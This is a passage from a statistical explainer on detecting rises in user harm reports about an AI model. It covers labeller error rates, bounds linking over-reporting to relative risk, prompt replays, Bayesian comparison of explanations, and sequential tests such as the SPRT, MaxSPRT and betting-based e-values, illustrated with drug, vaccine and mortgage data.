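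A sample of 94 also leaves the specificity uncertain, between roughly 91% and 99%. In the medication example, that means between about 2 and 18 wrongly flagged reports a week. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 hand-labelled reports from outside the theme, or fifteen weeks' worth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to allocate the hand-labelling to narrow it.

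For a rare theme, it is easier to have a person read every flagged report and remove the false ones. Eight a week is manageable. But this doesn't catch the reports that the labeller misses. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that checked automated transaction agents in live use caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true share from a count of zero, so the team should also read a random sample of unflagged reports from time to time.

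Error rates can also differ between the two things the team wants to compare. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. The denominator of the correction, $J=q_0+q_1-1$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single set of error rates, one biology comparison came out confidently in favour of the worse model. Those graders were far weaker than the labeller in the medication example, whose $J$ is 0.93. Still, an update that changes how the assistant writes also changes what users quote in their complaints, so it is worth measuring the labeller's errors separately for reports from before and after the update.

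The weekly share of medication complaints can rise even when their number doesn't, because the denominator is the total number of reports. If the developer fixes a login bug and the total falls from 200 to 130 a week, the usual four medication complaints rise from 2% of the total to 3.1%, which is above the tolerated level. The team should therefore keep the raw counts next to the shares.

The reference share needs the same care. For a theme, the team takes it from a quiet period before the update, using the same labeller and the same definition. For a group of people, the team may have to estimate it, and it changes as different people start using the product.

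### From over-represented reports to harm

Suppose the number is sound and a group really does make up more of the reports than of the users. Dai and colleagues work out what follows about harm. Let $Y=1$ mean that a person was harmed and $R=1$ that the person reported. The *report-to-incidence ratio* is

$$\rho=\frac{\Pr[R=1]}{\Pr[Y=1]},\qquad \rho_G=\frac{\Pr[R=1\mid G]}{\Pr[Y=1\mid G]},$$

for the whole population and for group $G$. It compares the number of reports with the number of harms. Mistaken reports count too, so it is not the proportion of harmed people who complain. The *relative risk* $RR_G=\Pr[Y=1\mid G]/\Pr[Y=1]$ is how much more often the group suffers the harm than people in general. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population is

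$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0}=\frac{\Pr[R=1\mid G]}{\Pr[R=1]}=\frac{\rho_G}{\rho}\times RR_G .$$

Over-representation is thus extra reporting multiplied by extra harm, and the reports reveal only the product. If the group is over-represented by at least a factor $\beta$, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most $b$ times the average, then

$$RR_G\ \ge\ \beta/b .$$

Suppose people over 65 are 8% of the assistant's users but send 14% of the reports about harmful medication advice, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If they send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. If they might send 1.75 times as many, the lower bound falls to 1 and the reports are no evidence of extra harm.

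Nobody can determine $b$ from the reports alone, and 1.25 may be too low. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints from real mortgage data, assuming that every rejected applicant complained, and the ratio for the most extreme group was 2.3 times the average. They counted only the rejection of financially healthy applicants as harm, so groups with many other rejections appeared to over-report.

A second result bounds the *incidence* $I_G=\Pr[Y=1\mid G]$, the proportion of the group that suffers the harm. Let $\gamma^{TR}$ be how often harmed members of the group report and $\gamma^{FR}$ how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the whole population. Splitting the group's reports into true and mistaken ones gives

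$$\frac{\mu_G}{\mu_G^0}=\gamma^{TR}I_G+\gamma^{FR}(1-I_G),\qquad\text{so}\qquad I_G\ \ge\ \frac{\beta-\gamma^{FR}}{\gamma^{TR}-\gamma^{FR}},$$

provided that harmed people report more often than unharmed ones. In Dai and colleagues' example, $\beta$ is 1.5, unharmed members report at the average rate and harmed members at twice that rate. The bound is then 0.5, meaning that at least half the group has been harmed.

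That alarming figure depends on assuming that harm only doubles a person's tendency to report. Where hardly anyone reports, a hundredfold increase is just as plausible, and the bound is then 0.5/99, or about 0.5%. If unharmed members report at 1.5 times the average rate, the bound is zero. The formula is most useful for identifying which assumption a claim about incidence depends on.

A team can also use both results to choose $\beta$. If it wants to know about any group harmed 20% more often than average, and allows for over-reporting by a factor of up to 1.25, it should set $\beta$ to $1.2\times1.25=1.5$.

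These bounds compare groups within one population. Dai and colleagues point out that a comparison with past frequency, which is what the medication example uses, needs an analysis of its own. A simple version treats the change in the theme's share as a product of changes:

$$\frac{\text{share now}}{\text{share before}}=\frac{E\times H\times C}{T}.$$

Here $E$ is the change in the number of medication questions, $H$ the change in harmful answers per question, $C$ the change in complaints per harmful answer, and $T$ the change in the total number of reports. In the example, the share rises from 2% to 5%, a factor of 2.5, while the total stays the same. The assistant might be giving harmful answers 2.5 times as often. Or medication questions and complaints per harmful answer might each be up by 25%, and harmful answers per question up by 60%, since $1.25\times1.25\times1.6=2.5$.

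The reports supply only the left-hand side and $T$. A developer can count medication questions in its logs, but an outsider can't. Estimating $H$ requires examining the assistant's answers, and estimating $C$ requires finding people who received harmful answers and asking whether they complained. Dai and colleagues say that without usage data, nobody can draw strong conclusions about causes or absolute prevalence from the r/ChatGPT posts. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of side-effect reports, can't be used to calculate the true incidence of side effects because it has no reliable count of how many people took each drug.

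### Who reports, and when

In medicine, which has decades of evidence on how people report harm, most harm never enters the databases. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* puts the share of adverse reactions that voluntary reporting misses at about 95%. A low reporting rate would be tolerable if it were the same for all events, but *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* cites studies in which people reported serious events more often than minor ones. Conspicuous events also generate more reports than inconspicuous ones.

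The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, but at first the World Health Organization's database held extremely few reports of them. Many people took the drug for rheumatic diseases that also increase the risk, so a doctor who saw a heart attack had little reason to blame the drug. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that medical records and insurance claims could have revealed the problem in 2000 or 2001, about four years before the reports did. Someone who falls ill a month after following an AI assistant's bad advice may also fail to connect the illness to the advice.

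Publicity can push the count the other way, as happened with two changes to the thyroid medicine levothyroxine. In Israel in 2011, a manufacturer changed the formula of its levothyroxine tablet without health workers knowing. They saw patients with hormonal problems but did not attribute them to the tablets, and only some of the cases reached the health ministry, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. In France in 2017, a new levothyroxine formula was introduced amid heavy media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, 42% of the national total for all medicines. Investigators found no pharmacological reason for the surge, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. The French patients may still have felt unwell, but the two counts are not a reliable way to judge which change did more harm.

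The best measurement of a surge in adverse reaction reports comes from New Zealand, where the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted six reports a month before any coverage, about 25 a month while newspapers covered the switch in early 2018, and 79 a month from September to December, after television news covered it. The number then fell back to around its old level. The surge followed the television coverage rather than the switch, which had happened the year before.

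Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24, but reports of dizziness, which they did not mention, also rose, from 0.2 a month to 7. So a rise in symptoms that the coverage never mentioned does not rule out publicity as the cause. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects notice or develop them. Their data can't distinguish this from the possibility that patients had already felt ill for months and learned from television that they could report it.

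A team can take the reports as they come, make explicit assumptions about reporting, or collect outside evidence, for instance by verifying a sample of reports. It can also try to influence who reports. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that turn out to be right, and publishing running summaries so that people see which problems others have raised. But payment can attract people who want to game the system, and a public summary can prompt complaints, as a television programme can. In a short workshop paper, they have begun to model the choice to report mathematically, to find out which rewards would produce good reports and how to draw reliable conclusions when the people who report are not a random sample. They describe this as work in progress, so for now a team has to rely on assumptions and checks.

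### Five explanations for one rise

In the medication example, the share of complaints has risen from 2% to 5% since the update. The table lists five explanations, what each predicts, and a check that would distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The update changed the model | More harmful answers per medication question, starting with the rollout and only for users on the new version | Put the same prompts to both versions |
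| Users ask more medication questions | More medication conversations, with the same proportion of harmful answers | Count medication conversations in the logs |
| A press story prompted complaints | A rise from the day of publication, including complaints about old conversations and the old version, then a decline | Sort complaints by the date of the conversation instead of the date of the report |
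| The labeller changed | A higher share in old reports too, when today's labeller reads them again | Relabel an archived batch and read the flagged reports by hand |
| Chance | A return to about four complaints a week | Count the following weeks' reports |

Rejecting "no increase" counts against only the explanation in the last row. The other four explanations all predict more complaints labelled as medication advice, so a test of the count alone cannot distinguish them.

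Some checks are easier to run than others. Relabelling old reports takes an afternoon, while the press check needs a form that records when the conversation took place. Background knowledge can sometimes replace a check. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, came into much wider use around the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports linking it to pemphigus, a blistering skin disease, increased. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* acknowledges that heavy press coverage of the drug could have prompted reports. But apart from one case report in 2006, nobody had publicly connected the drug with pemphigus, so the coverage gave people no particular reason to report the two together.

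### Replaying fixed prompts

The most direct check on the model is to *replay* a fixed set of prompts. The team sends the same 500 medication questions to the old version and the new one. A pharmacist then judges whether each answer is harmful, without knowing which version wrote it. Suppose the pharmacist finds 4 harmful answers from the old version and 19 from the new one.

If the two versions behave alike, each of the 23 harmful answers is equally likely to have come from either. The question is then how often 23 tosses of a fair coin give at least 19 heads:

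$$\Pr[X\ge19]=\frac{1}{2^{23}}\sum_{k=19}^{23}\binom{23}{k}=\frac{10{,}903}{8{,}388{,}608}\approx0.13\%.$$

The team should leave out any prompts that drew a harmful answer from both versions, because they don't distinguish the versions. Excluding them would make the result even less likely to arise by chance. With one shared prompt, for example, the split is 3 against 18, and the probability falls to 0.07%.

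The result shows that the new version does worse on these prompts, but not how often it does worse with real users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes prompt sets built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Likewise, 19 out of 500 does not mean that 3.8% of medication answers are harmful.

The team can also avoid biasing the comparison by using prompts collected before the update. If they took the prompts from complaints about the new version, that version would already have failed on every one, so it could look worse than the old one even if the two were equally good.

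The replay also has to go through the product people use. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three product changes and found that the API, through which outside programs call the model directly, was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model's weights had not changed. A replay through the API would therefore have missed the real problem users were reporting.

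### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule combines these pieces of evidence. For explanations $H_1,\dots,H_5$ and data $D$,

$$\Pr[H_i\mid D]=\frac{\Pr[D\mid H_i]\,\Pr[H_i]}{\sum_j\Pr[D\mid H_j]\,\Pr[H_j]}.$$

The *prior* $\Pr[H_i]$ is how probable the team thought the explanation was before seeing the data. The *likelihood* $\Pr[D\mid H_i]$ is how probable the data would be if the explanation were true. The priors in the table below are assumed for this example. They give half the probability to the explanation that nothing changed and divide the rest among the other four.

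The first piece of evidence is one week with ten medication complaints out of 200, too few to count as a signal under the team's rule. If the share were still 2%, exactly ten complaints would occur in about 0.5% of weeks. For simplicity, this example assumes that each of the other explanations would raise the share to 5%, in which case exactly ten would occur in 12.8% of weeks. (A labeller that previously made no mistakes would cause this rise if its specificity fell to about 97%.)

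The second piece of evidence is the replay. If the update made harmful answers 2.5 times as frequent, in line with the complaints, the probability of a split of exactly 4 and 19 is 9.9%. If the model has not changed, the probability is 0.11%. The split is therefore about 94 times as likely under the first hypothesis, which is evidence that the model changed. The team has to choose the 2.5 before it sees the replay, because fitting it to the result afterwards would exaggerate the evidence.

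| Explanation | Prior (assumed) | After ten complaints in a week | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | 15% | 28.9% | 97.4% |
| More medication questions | 10% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Press story | 15% | 28.9% | 1.0% |
| Changed labeller | 10% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

The weekly count nearly rules out chance, but it leaves a changed model and a press story equally likely, as they were at the start. More weeks of counting would not tell them apart. The replay does, because a changed model is the only one of the five explanations that predicts a difference between the versions.

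People will disagree about the priors, but a sceptic who gives the changed model 2% instead of 15%, and moves the other 13 points to chance, still ends up giving it 83%. The likelihoods are as open to question as the priors. If the pharmacist could tell from the style which version wrote an answer, the factor of 94 would be much weaker evidence.

A bigger problem with the last column is that the calculation assumes exactly one explanation is true. Evidence for a changed model therefore counts as evidence against a press story, whose probability drops from 28.9% to 1%, even though the replay did not test for press coverage. Newspapers also tend to write about harmful updates, so the two are likely to occur together. The 1% is at most the probability that a press story was the only cause.

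Problems with several simultaneous causes are fairly common in practice. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The cause was three separate infrastructure bugs, so an investigation that stopped after finding one would have left the other two in place. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

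Even after the replay has shown that the model changed, the team should count the medication questions and check the dates of the conversations. Suppose these checks support the mixed account, with 25% more questions, users 25% more likely to complain and 60% more harmful answers per question. Then twice as many harmful answers are reaching users as before the update ($1.25\times1.6$), not 2.5 times as many. Rolling the update back would remove only the 60% increase in harmful answers per question. The share of medication complaints would fall to about 3.1%, still slightly above the team's limit, and a team that had blamed the whole rise on the model would wrongly conclude that the rollback had failed.

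## Testing one hypothesis while reports keep arriving

The weekly test in the medication example has a 4% risk of a false alarm when the true share is exactly 3%, but only for a single week that the team picked in advance. In practice, a team checks the count every Monday, has no set end date, and wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

If the team applies the same rule afresh each week, the probability of at least one false alarm within $n$ weeks is $1-0.96^n$. That is 34% after ten weeks and 88% after a year.

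Testing the running total each week produces fewer false positives than testing each week's count separately, because successive totals share most of their data and tend to err together. But repeated tests of the total still raise the risk of a false positive. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts how McPherson, a statistician, explained the problem in a short note for doctors who run clinical trials. He showed that ten tests on accumulating data raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to nearly 20%. Holding each test to a threshold of 1.07% brings the overall risk back to 5%. McPherson wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of their tests beforehand, which suits a trial with an end date but not the open-ended monitoring of a chatbot.

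If there is no limit on how many times the data are tested, the risk of a false alarm rises to 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). When the null hypothesis is true, the p-value keeps fluctuating between 0 and 1 as data arrive, and eventually falls below any fixed threshold. In simulations that tested after every observation, the false-alarm rate was more than double the intended rate by 10,000 observations. At 200 reports a week, monitoring would reach that number in less than a year.

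### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald solved the problem for quality control in factories with the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT. It compares two specific claims, in this case that the share of medication complaints is 3% and that it is 5%. Let $X_i$ be 1 if report $i$ is about harmful medication advice and 0 if it isn't. After $t$ reports, the team computes

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\Pr[X_i\mid \text{share is }5\%]}{\Pr[X_i\mid \text{share is }3\%]}.$$

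The ratio starts at 1. Each medication report multiplies it by 0.05/0.03, or 1.667, and every other report multiplies it by 0.95/0.97, or 0.979. Wald's test stops with a signal when the ratio reaches an upper limit and stops in favour of the null when it falls to a lower one. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a missed harm, his approximate limits are $0.9/0.05=18$ and $0.1/0.95\approx0.11$. A team that plans to keep monitoring can drop the lower limit and set the upper one at $1/0.05=20$, which keeps the false-alarm risk at or below 5% however long it monitors.

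A week with ten medication complaints out of 200 multiplies the evidence by 3.2, and three such weeks bring it to about 31. A normal week, with four, multiplies it by 0.13. The order in which the reports arrive doesn't affect the product, so the rule comes down to a running total:

| Weeks since the update | Complaints needed for a signal | Average total at a 3% share | Average total at a 5% share |
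|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 37 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 30 | 50 |

The one-off test needed only eleven complaints in its week. The threshold in the first row is three higher because that test can be repeated as more reports arrive.

To see how long a signal takes on average, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. If the true share is 5%, the logarithm of the evidence grows per report by

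$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.03}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.97}\approx 0.00575.$$

The threshold of 20 has a logarithm of 3.00, so the evidence reaches it after roughly 520 reports on average, or 2.6 weeks. This estimate ignores *overshoot*. The evidence can cross the threshold only on a medication report, which adds 0.51 to the logarithm, so it usually lands somewhat above 20. With overshoot included, the average is between 521 and 610 reports. Single runs vary far more, with a standard deviation of around 460 reports, and roughly one time in eight the team would wait more than five weeks.

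Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average if one of the two claims is true. If the true share is 4%, a test built to detect 5% takes about 6,900 reports, or 35 weeks, while a test built for 4% would take under ten weeks. If the true share is below 3.9%, the evidence for 5% shrinks on average, and the team may never get a signal even if the share is above the team's limit.

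### The maximised version used for vaccines

Vaccine monitors have the same difficulty. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* sets out Wald's test for counts of side effects, where the user must fix in advance how many times more common the side effect would be if the drug caused it. Nobody knows that number for a new vaccine. The usual remedy is the *maximised* SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which uses whatever increase fits the data best. If monitors have seen $c$ events and would have expected $m$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for an $r$-fold increase is $(1-r)m+c\ln r$. When $c$ is larger than $m$, the best-fitting $r$ is $c/m$, which gives

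$$\mathrm{LLR}=(m-c)+c\ln\frac{c}{m}.$$

Because this picks $r$ after seeing the data, it exaggerates the evidence, and a threshold of 20 would produce too many false alarms. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) computes exact thresholds that correct for this exaggeration. They depend on the maximum length of monitoring, $T$, which users express as the number of events they would expect in that time if the product were safe. With a 5% false-alarm risk and $T = 100$, the LLR must reach 3.95, compared with 3.00 for Wald's ratio.

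In the medication example, the team expects six complaints a week at the tolerated share, so a $T$ of 100 lasts about 17 weeks. If complaints average ten a week, each week adds about 1.11 to the LLR, and the total passes 3.95 in the fourth week. This is slower than Wald's test when the team has guessed the increase correctly, but it still works when nobody can guess. For the same $T$, Kulldorff and Silva find that the test detects a 50% increase 97.8% of the time. When it does, it signals after an average of 29.9 expected events, or five weeks in the example. Detecting a doubling takes an average of 9.3 expected events, about a week and a half.

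The first event alone can trigger a signal if it comes early enough. With a $T$ of 20, this happens if monitors would have expected fewer than about 0.01 events by then. Kulldorff and Silva therefore tested requiring a minimum number of events before a signal. This prevents false alarms from the first few events, so the threshold can be lower for the rest. If the true risk has doubled and $T$ is 20, requiring six events raises the power from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortens the average wait for a signal from 6.96 to 6.57 expected events. They suggest a minimum of three to six. Their priorities differ from those of a clinical trial, where every extra patient costs money, because running a monitoring system for longer costs little, while each week of delay in signaling exposes everyone who uses the product.

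The main user of MaxSPRT is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that collects medical records from health plans. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes the start of this work, which used weekly data from eight health plans on a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. By 2015 the project was monitoring all new childhood vaccines this way. More recently, *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied the test monthly to COVID-19 vaccines.

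Correcting for repeated looks does not correct for other sources of error. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes how the Datalink team tried out its methods on older vaccines with known risks before settling on them. The old whole-cell vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough appeared to cause fewer seizures than the acellular one, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The raw data showed strong trends in seizure rates over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data. For an AI team, making a complaint form easier to find could produce a similar trend in reported harms.

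The thresholds also assume that old data don't change, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". Medical records change as late entries and corrections come in. Reports about an AI model also change whenever the team runs a new labeller over the archive or removes duplicates it had already counted.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

E-values avoid MaxSPRT's need for an end date and for lengthy numerical calculations to set its thresholds. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define an *e-value* as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An *e-process* is a running series of such quantities whose value is still an e-value whenever one stops, even if one decides when to stop by looking at the data.

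*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains this with a betting game. A gambler starts with \$1 and in each round puts all his money into tickets that cost \$1 each. A ticket's payout depends on the next piece of data. He may design the ticket however he likes, as long as its expected payout, given everything seen so far, is no more than \$1 if the null is true. He therefore can't make money on average if the null is true. If he gets rich, either he was lucky or the null is false, and his wealth measures the evidence against the null.

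In the medication example, the gambler bets that the next report will be about medication. Before it arrives, he chooses a stake $\lambda_t$, and his wealth then becomes

$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,(X_t-0.03)\big).$$

If the true share is $\theta$, the expected multiplier is $1+\lambda_t(\theta-0.03)$. Under the null hypothesis ($\theta$ is 3% or less), this is at most 1 for any stake of zero or more. With a stake of 0.687, a medication report multiplies the wealth by 1.667 and any other report multiplies it by 0.979. Wald's test uses the same multipliers and is a special case of the betting game with a fixed stake. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes the likelihood ratio as the simplest e-value. MaxSPRT does not fit the game because its user chooses the best bet after the results are in.

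The threshold comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *Ville's inequality* limits the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ when the null is true:

$$\Pr\big[M_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{ for some } t\big]\le\alpha .$$

The proof is short. Suppose the gambler plans to stop as soon as he has \$20, or after $n$ reports if he never gets that far. No round is in his favour, so he expects to finish with at most \$1. If he had more than a 5% chance of reaching \$20, those cases alone would contribute more than $0.05\times20=1$ dollar to that expectation. The remaining cases can't bring it back down, because his wealth is never negative. So his chance of reaching \$20 is at most 5%. This holds for every $n$, however large, so it also holds if he plays forever. In symbols, if $\tau$ is the moment he reaches $1/\alpha$,

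$$1\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[M_{\min(\tau,n)}\big]\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\,\Pr[\tau\le n].$$

Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents it as an extension of Markov's inequality, an older result that gives the same bound for a single look at a time fixed in advance. Ville's theorem allows any number of looks without raising the threshold.

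The bound is fairly tight. With a stake of 0.687, the wealth at the moment of crossing lies between 20 and 33.3, because the last medication report can multiply it by no more than 1.667. If the share is exactly 3%, the probability of a false alarm is one divided by the average wealth at crossing, so it lies between 3% and 5%. A team that knows when it will stop can do a little better by using the lower thresholds that *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives for a fixed horizon. The team may still stop early, but if it continues past the horizon, the bound on false alarms may no longer hold.

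The team can also bet against many limits at once, say 2%, 2.5%, 3% and so on. The highest limit it has rejected is a lower bound for the true share, and the whole series of bounds is correct with 95% probability however often the team looks. Molitor and colleagues call such a series a *confidence sequence*. A team that gets a signal at 3% can therefore test the same reports against 4% without using up any more of its error allowance.

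### Learning how much to bet

The stake of 0.687 was the best one for a true share of 5%, but the team doesn't know the true share. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues give the general formula. If the highest tolerated share is $p_0$ and the true one is $p$, the best fixed stake is

$$\lambda^\star=\frac{p-p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)},$$

or 1 if this comes to more than 1, since they never let the stake exceed that. A gambler who stakes too little makes money slowly. One who stakes too much loses more on the other 95% of reports than he wins on the medication complaints.

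Their test learns the stake as reports arrive, with a method from portfolio theory called Online Newton Step. It starts with a stake of zero and after each report computes

$$z_t=\frac{X_t-p_0}{1+\lambda_t(X_t-p_0)},\qquad
\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{2}{2-\ln 3}\cdot\frac{z_t}{1+\sum_{s\le t}z_s^2},$$

then moves the result to the nearest value between 0 and 1. The number $z_t$ measures how much a slightly higher stake would have helped on the latest report. It is positive after a medication complaint and slightly negative after anything else. The sum in the denominator keeps growing, so the corrections get smaller. In the medication example, the first medication complaint earns nothing, because the stake is still zero, but it pushes the stake straight to 1. Each report about something else then lowers it by about 0.035 until the next medication complaint pushes it up again. The false-alarm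 guarantee survives all this, because the gambler always sets his stake before he sees the report it applies to.

Learning takes time, so the 520 reports calculated above are a best case. After $t$ reports, the logarithm of the learner's wealth is at most $\ln(t+1)/(2-\ln3)$ below the logarithm of what the best fixed stake would have earned. At 520 reports this maximum shortfall is 6.9, more than twice the logarithm of the threshold, so the bound does not guarantee any gain by then. In the worst case, the average logarithm of wealth reaches the logarithm of the threshold by about 2,000 reports, or ten weeks. The shortfall grows only logarithmically while the evidence grows in proportion to the number of reports, so the test eventually gives a signal for any share above the limit.

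### Three tests on vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues compared this betting test with two versions of a simpler one, the *sequential Z-test*, which counts the reports from a group and gives a signal when the count exceeds

$$t\,p_0+C\sqrt{2.07\,t\,\ln\frac{N(2+\log_2 t)^2}{\alpha}} .$$

The first term is the count expected at the tolerated share. The second is a safety margin for chance variation across all the looks and all $N$ groups under test. Setting $C$ to 1/2 gives the *finite-sample* version, whose guarantee is exact for any number of reports. Setting it to $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ gives the *asymptotic* version, whose margin is smaller but whose guarantee is only approximate until many reports have come in. Dai and colleagues applied the asymptotic version only after a minimum number of reports, so that early noise would not trigger it.

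The choice of $C$ matters most for rare themes, because a $C$ of 1/2 allows for as much chance variation as if the theme made up half of all reports. In the medication example, the asymptotic version has a $C$ of 0.17, and a share of 5% would typically exceed the margin after about 1,200 reports, or six weeks. The finite-sample version would need about 11,000 reports, which would take more than a year.

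The vaccine experiment used reports of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination from VAERS, the US vaccine database. Dai and colleagues sorted the reports by age and sex into 29 groups and allowed a 10% risk of at least one false alarm, divided equally among the groups. They fed in the reports in the order VAERS received them in 2021. The table gives the date each test flagged a group and the number of reports that had come in by then.

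| Factor $\beta$ | Group | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Men aged 18–29 | 34 (22 Feb) | 69 (28 Mar) | 61 (23 Mar) |
| 2 | Boys aged 12–17 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |
| 3 | Men aged 18–29 | 70 (30 Mar) | 111 (20 Apr) | 80 (5 Apr) |
| 3 | Boys aged 12–17 | 324 (18 May) | 612 (6 Jun) | 302 (15 May) |

Every test flagged young men before younger boys, because most of the boys could not get the vaccine until regulators authorised it for ages 12 to 15 in May.

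The result from one historical sequence could be a fluke, so they also shuffled the reports 100 times and ran the tests on each order at a factor of 2. Within the first 100 reports, the asymptotic test flagged at least one group in all 100 shuffles, the betting test in about 80, and the finite-sample test in about 20.

These numbers are impressively small, but Dai and colleagues had already filtered the VAERS reports to myocarditis, so the tests were only needed to identify who was getting it. They suggest that a team could have known to look for myocarditis from the case studies doctors published in early 2021. That is plausible, but because the reports were filtered in advance, the experiment can't show how long it would take to notice an unknown side effect among all the others.

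Some of the reference shares were also estimates. The government figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not by both together, so Dai and colleagues multiplied the two. The result is accurate only if the split between men and women was the same at every age. If young men were a larger share of vaccinated people than estimated, their over-representation among the reports would look larger than it was.

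### Three ways of reporting a refused mortgage

The second experiment was harder for the tests, and it allowed Dai and colleagues to check whether the groups they flagged had really suffered more harm. They used the mortgage data mentioned earlier, which covered 2019 applications for conventional loans to three large US lenders, and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was again the refusal of a financially healthy applicant, judged by debt relative to income. They simulated reports for about 183,000 applicants under three assumptions:

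- Under *correlated* reporting, refused applicants with healthy finances report 90% of the time, and the three weaker categories report 50%, 30% and 10% of the time.
- Under *all denials*, everyone who is refused reports.
- Under *anti-correlated* reporting, only 10% of the healthy applicants report, while the weaker categories report 50%, 70% and 90% of the time.

The table shows the number of reports before the first flag, averaged over 100 random orderings. The flagged group's true relative risk is in brackets.

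| Factor $\beta$ | Reporting | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Correlated | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| 1.2 | All denials | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
| 1.2 | Anti-correlated | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | Correlated | 316 (1.69) | 4,306 (1.73) | 1,542 (1.77) |
| 1.4 | All denials | 163 (1.62) | 3,214 (1.72) | 1,073 (1.72) |
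| 1.4 | Anti-correlated | 95 (1.47) | 2,215 (1.66) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | Correlated | 886 (1.68) | 11,755 (1.73) | 4,157 (1.82) |
| 1.6 | All denials | 586 (1.69) | 7,410 (1.72) | 2,714 (1.75) |
| 1.6 | Anti-correlated | 271 (1.05) | 4,668 (1.72) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | Correlated | 4,959 (1.74) | no flag in 40,000 | 16,425 (1.98) |
| 1.8 | All denials | 2,703 (1.72) | 29,751 (1.73) | 9,977 (1.89) |
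| 1.8 | Anti-correlated | 935 (1.58) | 14,072 (1.73) | 4,629 (1.76) |

When the factor was 1.8, the finite-sample test finished within 40,000 reports in only 76 of 100 runs under all denials, and the betting test did so in 99 of 100 runs under correlated reporting.

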